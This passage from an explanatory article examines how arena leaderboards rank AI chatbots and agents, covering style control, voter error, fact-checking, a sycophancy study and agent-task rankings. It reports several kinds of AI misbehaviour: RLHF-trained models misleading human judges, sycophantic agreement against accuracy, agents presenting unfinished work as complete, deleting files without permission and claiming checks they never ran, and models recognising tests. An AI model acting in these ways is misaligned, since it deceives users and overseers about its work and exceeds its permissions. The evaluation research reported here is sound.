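| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.079 to +0.054 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.063 to +0.035 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.223 to 0.000 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.485 to +0.097 |
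| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.367 to +0.209 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.149 to +0.073 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.314 to +0.199 |

The differences are tiny. For a ranking of n models, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in place) / (n × (n² − 1))

If two correctly ranked models eight places apart in the Epoch comparison of 38 models swapped places, the sum of squared rank differences would rise by 2 × 8² = 128. This would lower the correlation by 0.014, the whole difference between 0.717 and 0.703. With ten models, as on ARC-AGI-2, swapping two correctly ranked models two places apart is enough to produce the difference of 0.049.

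The correction did worse on all seven benchmarks, but these results aren't independent. Every row compares the same two rankings and includes many of the same models, and a model that is good at one test tends to be good at others. The 1 in 128 chance of seven coin tosses all coming up tails therefore doesn't apply here.

The comparison is evidence against a large improvement. On the Epoch index, the interval is consistent with the correction raising the correlation by about 0.05, but not by 0.1 or 0.2. The full correction seems to do even worse, and its intervals on the two comparisons with the most models only just include zero (−0.199 to +0.005 on the Epoch index). It may overcorrect by removing the benefit of a varied vocabulary, which could partly reflect names, facts and examples.

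The comparison leaves out the models for which the correction matters most. The researchers matched only identical versions of a model, and GPT-5.3, Mistral Medium 2508 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had no match on the Epoch index, so the comparison can't show whether the correction ranked them more accurately.

In a smaller second test, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model. People then compared the chatbots in blind battles. The chatbots' progress on benchmarks correlated at 0.73 with their raw ratings and 0.72 with their style-controlled ratings. With only ten models, that difference is negligible.

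Style control might instead bring one arena's ranking closer to another's. Correcting Compar:IA's ranking for formatting raised its correlation with Arena's style-controlled text ranking from 0.768 to 0.808, and with Arena's raw ranking from 0.792 to 0.800. Both increases could be due to chance. Closer agreement would also be weak evidence of accuracy, since the two arenas' voters may share the same tastes.

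### Why benchmarks can't settle it

Even a much bigger comparison with benchmarks might not reveal whether style misleads voters. Suppose a teacher gives extra marks for neat handwriting. If the neatest pupils happen to know the subject best, the extra marks will bring the teacher's ranking closer to the exam results, even though handwriting has nothing to do with knowledge.

On Compar:IA, a model's average use of bold, lists and headers has a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating. The correlation is still 0.46 after correcting the ratings for style, so models that format heavily seem to win for other reasons too. If capable models tend to format heavily, even a bias towards formatting that is unrelated to answer quality would push the raw ranking in roughly the right direction, and removing it could make the ranking match benchmarks less well.

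Benchmarks also measure only part of what people want from a chatbot. Style control could rank models more fairly on how well they explain tenancy law without bringing the ranking closer to scores on a competition mathematics test.

### Bias or quality?

Voters may like bold type and long answers whatever they contain, in which case style control removes a bias. But better answers may also tend to be longer and better organised, in which case style control removes some of the quality the ranking is meant to measure. Both are probably true to some extent.

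Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell from their data whether voters reward style itself or better answers that happen to be well formatted. Bold text was associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning in battles between low-rated models and 13.5% higher odds in battles between high-rated ones. Style may sway people more when both answers are poor, but among weak models a well-organised answer may also be more likely to address the question correctly. The models with the most formatting also lost the most points after the correction (a correlation of −0.98), which shows only that the correction worked as designed.

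Liu used Arena's votes to argue that style biases voters. If style were only a stand-in for a model's quality, it should stop predicting the winner when two models are equally strong, yet it still predicted winners somewhat better than chance. But equally strong models don't give equally good answers to every prompt. One may answer better about contracts and the other about cooking. If the better answer also tends to be the fuller one, style could predict the winner even without bias.

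Fradkin and colleagues found that longer answers still win Arena's votes when accuracy is about the same, which is a stronger reason to suspect bias. But one of two equally accurate answers can still leave out something the user needed.

Longer answers can be worse. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer. Preference scores were also negatively associated with the parts of the marking scheme that matter for safety. Winning comparisons was therefore a poor guide to safety here, though this doesn't prove that length caused the bad choices.

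However, many people say they want detail. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 32% of participants praised an answer's detail in their comments and 12% praised brevity. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. That looks more like a real preference than a trick of presentation. It also means that one correction can't suit everybody, because readers differ in how much length they find useful.

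In the first round of a study by Huang and colleagues, the chatbot trained by the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave very short answers, with a median of 61 tokens. Style control raised its rating by 91 points, but it still came last, 207 points behind a reference model from NVIDIA. The agent then received the votes and trained its chatbot for three more days. The median answer length rose to 508 tokens, and the gap shrank to 35 points.

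Both gaps are corrected for style. If the correction fully removed the effect of length, answers that were longer but no better shouldn't have changed the gap much. So either the longer answers were better, or the correction is too weak when lengths differ this much. The extra training may also have improved the chatbot in other ways. But length isn't the only thing that matters, because the median answer from the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 tokens to 305, and the chatbot stayed level with the NVIDIA model.

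### Formatting as help for the reader

Formatting may itself make an answer better, a possibility that the choice between bias and quality leaves out. For example, a tenant who wants to know the notice period will find it faster if it is in bold.

Research on learning supports this. Teachers and textbook designers use headings, emphasis and arrows to direct attention, which psychologists call signalling. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, covering 103 studies and 12,201 people. On average, signalling helped people remember the material and apply it to new problems. It also drew their eyes to the relevant parts and made the work feel less demanding.

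If bold type does the same in a chatbot's answer, voters are right to reward it, and style control removes points the model earned. But people who design teaching materials generally know which parts matter. A chatbot can bold the wrong notice period as easily as the right one, and the tenant will then find the wrong answer faster. The studies also measured learning rather than which of two texts people preferred.

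The meta-analysis does not directly support Zilinskas and colleagues' idea that signalling explains why bold mattered less in longer conversations. Its closest comparison was between learners with more and less prior knowledge of the subject, and signalling helped both groups about equally.

### An experiment that would help decide

A simple way to run the randomised trial that Zilinskas and colleagues recommend would be to toss a coin for each answer in an ordinary battle and strip out its bold and headers on tails. In half of the battles, only one answer would keep its formatting. If formatting has no effect on votes, that answer should win half of those battles.

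An arena wouldn't need many votes to detect an effect of formatting. If formatting improved an answer's odds of winning by 11%, the figure for bold in the full Compar:IA regression, the formatted answer would win 52.6% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 2,900 battles with one formatted answer, which means about 5,800 battles in total. Compar:IA has collected roughly that many decisive French votes in an average month.

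This would show whether formatting wins votes, but not whether voters are wrong to reward it. The arena would also need to measure what people learned from the answer. After the vote, it could ask some visitors a question that the answer should have settled, such as how much notice the tenant has to give. It could also include some answers with a known mistake.

If people understood formatted answers better and caught just as many mistakes, the extra votes would reflect quality; otherwise, they would reflect bias. The result could easily differ between, say, legal advice and poetry, so the arena should report it for each kind of prompt.

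If the researchers' signalling hypothesis is right, adding or removing formatting should change more votes after a single message than in a longer conversation. The same experiment could test this. With visitors' consent, the site could also record how they scroll and how long they spend on each part, to check whether bold type guides their reading.

*From Lists to Emojis* includes an example of what a bias might look like. GPT-4 preferred the slightly more rigorous of two correct mathematics answers until the other had bold type.

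Testing the effect of length needs a different experiment. Editors could shorten an answer while keeping every fact and step of reasoning, and the arena could randomly show voters the short or the long version. If voters still preferred the long version, they would be rewarding padding. The editors would have to cut carefully, because an example that looks like padding to an expert may make the answer clear to a beginner.

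### The case for publishing both

Until someone runs these experiments, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and corrected rankings side by side. The gap between a model's two ranks would show how much its position depends on presentation, without implying that either rank is the true one. They also want arenas to say plainly that correcting for length may remove some credit for completeness.

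The two rankings measure different things, which is a good reason to show both. In the second round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra and the NVIDIA model had almost the same style-controlled rating, at 1,061 and 1,054. But when the researchers ran extra battles between them, the NVIDIA model won 39 and lost 18. Those results matter to someone choosing between the two as they are, because users see each model's answers in its own style. A company that plans to impose its own length and format on the answers may learn more from the style-controlled ratings.

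Arena and Compar:IA already offer both versions, so the proposal would mostly change what visitors see first. That matters because the press, and even prediction markets, tend to use the default. A two-column table would make it obvious that GPT-5.3 can rank 1st or 47th depending on a setting.

Publishing two rankings lets companies advertise whichever one favors them, but they can already do that, and it is easier to spot when the two rankings appear side by side. Arenas would create a bigger problem if they published many corrected rankings, or changed the list of features after seeing the results, because almost any company could then find a version that favored its model. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the corrections in advance.

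The argument for making the style-corrected ranking an arena's default is stronger on incentives than on accuracy. Even if long, well-formatted answers are usually better today, a ranking that rewards length and formatting gives developers a reason to add them where they don't help. Style control removes most of that reward, but it also gives too little credit to models that format their answers well.

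## Does a high rank mean that a model is useful?

A high rank is good evidence that people like a model's answers, fair evidence that the model is capable, and weak evidence that what it says is true. It can also be a poor guide to how well a model does a particular kind of work. For example, the model at the top of Arena's text ranking in November 2026 came seventh on the site's measure of coding.

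A vote could reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it helps with a task or whether the voter enjoys reading it. For the tenant who wants to end a lease, a correct answer gives the right notice period, a helpful one gets a valid letter to the landlord on time, and an enjoyable one is clear, friendly and reassuring. These qualities often occur together, but an answer can state the law correctly without showing the tenant what to write, or give the wrong date in a friendly tone. The tenant votes before sending the letter and probably without checking the date, so the tenant can be sure only of having enjoyed the answer.

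### How often does the wrong answer win?

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the voter chose an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one over an answer that correctly said they differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so someone who used the round pan for a recipe meant for the rectangular one would have nearly half the batter left over.

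Surge competes with Arena for developers' money, and its article doesn't explain how Surge chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it handled ties, so the figure is hard to judge. The article puts the result under the heading "52% Wrong", but Surge could disagree with a vote without finding a factual error in the winning answer. If there were no ties, two people choosing at random would disagree half the time, so 52% would mean that the voters' choices had no relation to Surge's. That is hard to believe of a random sample, because accurate answers do much better in other analyses of Arena's votes.

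The site's founders had made a more careful check in their original paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They asked graduate students to look up the facts and then judge a sample of battles. Voters agreed with these experts 72% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But all of these battles set GPT-4 Turbo against a much weaker model, which made the better answer easier to spot than it would be between two of today's leading models.

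Independent estimates from Fradkin and colleagues, covering many more models, imply that an answer scoring 3 out of 10 for accuracy beats one scoring 7 about 27% of the time. A language model gave those scores, so 27% is only a rough error rate for voters, but it is much more believable than Surge's estimate.

Training on people's approval can make errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. After the training, the models were correct no more often, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. These people were judging one answer at a time and trying to be accurate.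 An arena voter can compare two answers, which might expose a mistake, but has no particular reason to spend ten minutes looking for one.

### Arena's own fact-check

In July 2026, Arena published a fact-check of about 130,000 text battles. Software split each answer into individual claims and kept those that someone could verify on the web, such as a statement about a programming library's default setting. Search agents then estimated how likely each claim was to be true.

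The average answer made five such claims, and 87% of claims were true. If errors fell independently, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false one (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in the harder questions, so the real share is likely to be lower, but voters would still have many false statements to catch. Accuracy was lowest on legal and government questions, such as the tenant's.

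Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between vote scores and factual accuracy scores, and called the two "largely orthogonal". This is consistent with the finding that accurate answers usually win. Voters often notice when one answer is badly wrong. But if one model gets 88% of its claims right and another 86%, the difference will rarely show in a single battle, and length, relevance or tone can easily outweigh it.

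Arena used the results to build an alternative ranking, which fits each model's score to votes and fact-checks together:

total penalty = (1 − w) × penalty for misforecasting votes + w × penalty for misforecasting fact-checks

The fact-checks have a default weight w of 25%. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of 70 points, but averages 40% in the fact-checks. With just these two models, the best forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, and A's lead falls to 35 points. As w rises, most OpenAI and Grok models gain or stay about level, while Claude and Gemini models stay about level or lose. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply.

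This is more direct than style control because it looks for errors instead of penalising features that might distract from them. But the software compares the average truth of the claims, so an answer with nine true claims and one false one loses to an answer with a single true claim. It also treats a wrong founding date the same as a wrong notice period. A model that makes no claims ties with one whose claims are true, so only the votes stop a model from doing well by saying nothing. The 25% is a judgement about how much accuracy should count, and a different weight would give a different order.

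Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that the default ranking still leaves out fact-checking, so visitors see the fact-checked version only if they select it from a menu of corrections.

### An assistant that people liked less

People can also rate an assistant lower without getting less out of it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain of Duke University compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, three of them with added standing instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful, and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They told a mildly sycophantic version to look for merit in the user's views and criticise gently, and a strongly sycophantic one to agree even if that made its answers less accurate. They left the fourth version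 unmodified.

The researchers first gave the four versions standard tests. All four did equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, but their results differed when a simulated user kept pressing them for a wrong answer, as the second row of the table shows.

| | Objective | Unmodified | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions correct | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
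| Correct after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions that changed the user's opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average gain in email score (0–5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average words added to the email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

In the first experiment, 200 Americans each talked with one of the versions about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They gave their opinion and their confidence before and after each discussion, then rated the assistant on five-point scales.

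After adjustment, participants rated the objective version 0.71 to 0.81 points lower than the other three for respect and 0.47 to 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the unmodified version. The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. The objective version lowered people's confidence more often than the unmodified one, which may be good on a contested question. This result is less certain than the ratings because the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests.

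In the second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails. One complained to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and the other asked a property manager to deal with noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a first draft alone, asked their assistant for feedback at least twice, and revised the draft. The assistants could comment but not rewrite, and participants couldn't paste text into the draft. A larger OpenAI model then marked every draft, with no information about which assistant the writer had used or whether the draft was the first or the last.

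All four groups improved by about the same amount. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the group using the objective version finished 0.03 points ahead of the group using the unmodified version, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to +0.18. People who used the objective version added more words, significantly more than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but the extra revision made no measurable difference to quality.

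One version was rated roughly half a point or more lower, but the writing was not detectably worse. That is a gap between how much people enjoyed the feedback and how much it helped, though the two results come from different people doing different tasks. The emails were also fairly easy to write, so better feedback had little room to improve them.

The experiment is weaker evidence about correctness. The ratings come from policy discussions, which had no right answer to reward, and the accuracy scores come from automated tests that the participants never saw, so nobody chose a false answer over a true one. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the assistant's manner along with its willingness to disagree. Participants may have objected to a cold or stubborn tone, in which case a developer could fix the tone and keep the accuracy.

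The comparison between the unmodified and sycophantic versions may matter more for arenas. Making the model more sycophantic didn't improve its ratings, much as Conlon and Schwardmann found in their economic tasks. But a developer who made a model much firmer than its rivals would risk losing votes, even if users did their work just as well with it.

### The case for counting votes

Votes still have advantages over other measures. Arena visitors ask their own questions, while benchmark writers have to guess what users will want. Visitors also know what they meant by a vague request, so they can see at once that an answer has missed the point, even if a fact-checker would mark every claim in it as true.

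New prompts also arrive all the time, so a developer can't simply train on the answers. Many prompts repeat, though, so this protection is incomplete. When Arena announced its funding in October, it argued that a fixed benchmark fails once a model detects that it is being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). An ordinary question from a visitor is harder to recognize as a test. But developers can still enter a specially tuned version of a model, as Meta did.

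Vote-based rankings also agree fairly well with measures that don't use votes, as Compar:IA's did with capability benchmarks. This agreement would be unlikely if voters cared only about formatting and flattery.

The strongest argument that a high rank means a model is useful is that preference is sometimes the right thing to measure. In a conference presentation on Chatbot Arena, its founders called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". This is reasonable for a wedding speech, a bedtime story or a choice between two equally accurate explanations, because the person who asked is the best judge, and an answer they enjoy more is to that extent better. The argument gets weaker as the harm from an undetected mistake increases. For example, a tenant may be satisfied with an answer that gives the wrong notice period, and discover the mistake only when the landlord bills them.

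Even where preference is the right measure, a ranking averages the preferences of people who want different things. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 battles from SEAL Showdown. Users in science and engineering mainly wanted help solving problems, while lawyers relied heavily on the models for drafting. Profession also affected which models people preferred, beyond what the topic of the prompt could explain. A lawyer choosing a model would therefore do better to use a ranking based on lawyers' votes than one based on all users' votes.

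### Do expert prompts help?

In November 2025, Arena tried to get better judgements by launching Arena Expert, a ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users, about 5.5% of all prompts. Someone who asks a specialist's question is more likely to notice a bad answer.

The following month, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared rankings of 139 models on expert and general prompts and reported that the expert ranking separated the leading models more clearly. This would be expected if answers to easy prompts differ mainly in style. But LMArena applied style control to both sets of votes, so the comparison can't show whether expert users care less about style.

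Expertise probably helps people catch errors but doesn't stop presentation from influencing them. Researchers voting on SciArena penalised bad citations, but the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often switched to a weaker answer when it was longer.

Scores based only on expert prompts are also less precise. If 5.5% of a model's battles use such prompts, its confidence interval becomes about 4.3 times as wide, so a margin of ±5 overall would be about ±21 on expert prompts. Because the leaders' scores are so close, small changes in rank on expert prompts mean little. Only a large change would suggest that a model suits specialists better or worse than its overall rank implies.

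A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough, because some model has to come first even if every answer is poor. Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, used Arena's data to argue that models still fall short at satisfying expert users and rejecting questions with false premises, even as their scores keep rising.

### From votes to finished work

On 4 June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking that doesn't use head-to-head votes. It covers agents, which are models that carry out a job in steps with tools such as web search and a command line. Users give an agent their own work, and Arena evaluates how the work goes. Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks in one week. Coding was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video.

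The first version of the ranking combined five signals:

| Signal | What counts in the model's favour | Depends on the user's reaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is "approve" | Yes |
| Praise or complaint | Messages of praise outnumber complaints | Yes |
| Steerability | The user corrects the agent and accepts the fix | Yes |
| Recovery from command errors | The agent needs few attempts after a failed command | No |
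| Invented tools | The agent doesn't call tools that don't exist | No |

According to Arena's launch note, users downloaded more than 50,000 files that week, but downloads weren't among the five signals in the score. They would have been an ambiguous signal, since people download a spreadsheet to check it as well as to use it.

The site assigns a model to each session at random, which removes a serious confounder. If users chose their own models, the best ones might get the hardest jobs and look worse than they are. For each signal, Arena calculates:

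effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across all models

If 70% of tasks succeed with one model and the average across models is 60%, that model's effect is +10 percentage points. Arena averages a model's effects across the signals to get its "net improvement".

Three of the five signals still measure whether the user was pleased. That is less worrying here than in a chat, because people can often test the result, for example by running a program or checking that a website loads. But users can still approve bad work. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete instead of admitting what is missing, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may click "approve" and add a thank-you, which improves the agent's results on two signals.

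Random assignment also can't fix a badly designed signal, and two of the original five had the same flaw. Steerability counted only what happened after a correction. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes and fixes eight, while another makes one mistake and fails to fix it. The first would score 80% and the second zero, although most people would rather work with the second. Arena changed the signal on 30 September to give credit for getting things right the first time. On 12 October it made a similar change to the signal for command errors, which had ignored sessions without errors.

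The new version of that signal uses a language model to identify which commands failed because of the agent. This avoids rewarding the agent for pleasing the user but introduces the model's own biases, which can be large. In September, Arena (2026) reported that language models used as judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people do.

At least one of Arena's new measures is still based on users' preferences. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using programs trained on millions of users' choices, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). These rankings will presumably reflect voters' preferences, including their preference for longer answers.

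### Failures the user doesn't see

The Alignment Index, which Arena launched on 8 October 2026, measures misconduct that a satisfied user could miss. It covers unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without permission, and false attribution, such as crediting a statement to the wrong source. It also covers what Arena calls deceptive completion, in which an agent falsely claims to have finished a task.

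Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions of real work. It found that newer generations did better, but even leading models still deleted files without permission and reported checks they had not run. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

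These failures greatly affect how useful an agent is, but a vote after a short chat could hardly reveal them. An agent that falsely says it tested a program will look better than one that admits it ran out of time, at least until the program breaks.

### The same models in different rankings

Five models appear at the same setting in the top ten of both Arena's text ranking and its *Coding Index* (2026), which scores agents on real coding work. Both rankings date from 22 November 2026. The last column gives each model's place on one component of the index, which measures whether the model completed the task.

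| Model | Text ranking | Coding Index | Task completion in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Among these five, the rank correlation between the text ranking and the Coding Index is only 0.1. That low figure comes almost entirely from Carbon and Fable 5.2 swapping places, and with so few models it could easily have been very different. These models were also within 25 points of each other in the text ranking, so voters had hardly distinguished between them. A comparison that included weak models would almost certainly show more agreement.

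The differences seem to come from the kind of help the model is asked to give. The subject alone doesn't explain Carbon's fall, because Carbon also came first, by a single point, when Arena counted only text votes on software prompts. Explaining a bug in one message is a different job from finding it in somebody's files, fixing it and running the tests. A voter can compare two explanations in a minute, while a typical coding task took Fable 5.2 about an hour.

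Rankings from the summer show a similar pattern. In the text ranking that MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026) reprinted in July, Claude Opus 4.6 was fourth and the thinking version of the newer Opus 4.8 was 13th. In Agent Arena's overall ranking of 13 August (Arena, 2026), Opus 4.8 at its High setting was sixth and Opus 4.6 was 13th. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11th in the text ranking and fourth in the agent ranking. Claude Fable 5 was first and second, respectively.

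OpenAI's models have tended to do better on the newer measures than in the votes. They gained in the fact-checked ranking and did well on the Alignment Index. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, an autumn comparison of agents that offered the best results for their cost, put GPT-6 Astra second with a net improvement of 15%, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 20%. GPT-6 Astra had been eligible for the text ranking since September but wasn't in November's top ten. These results fit the idea that votes miss something the newer measures detect. However, all of these measures come from Arena, which sells evaluations to the companies involved, and no outside group has repeated them.

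A model's usefulness also depends on its cost. A typical coding task cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and $2.17 with Carbon, which finished in 17 minutes. Somebody with a difficult program to repair may be happy to pay 15 times as much for the better agent, but for a small script, Carbon could well be more useful despite ranking seventh.
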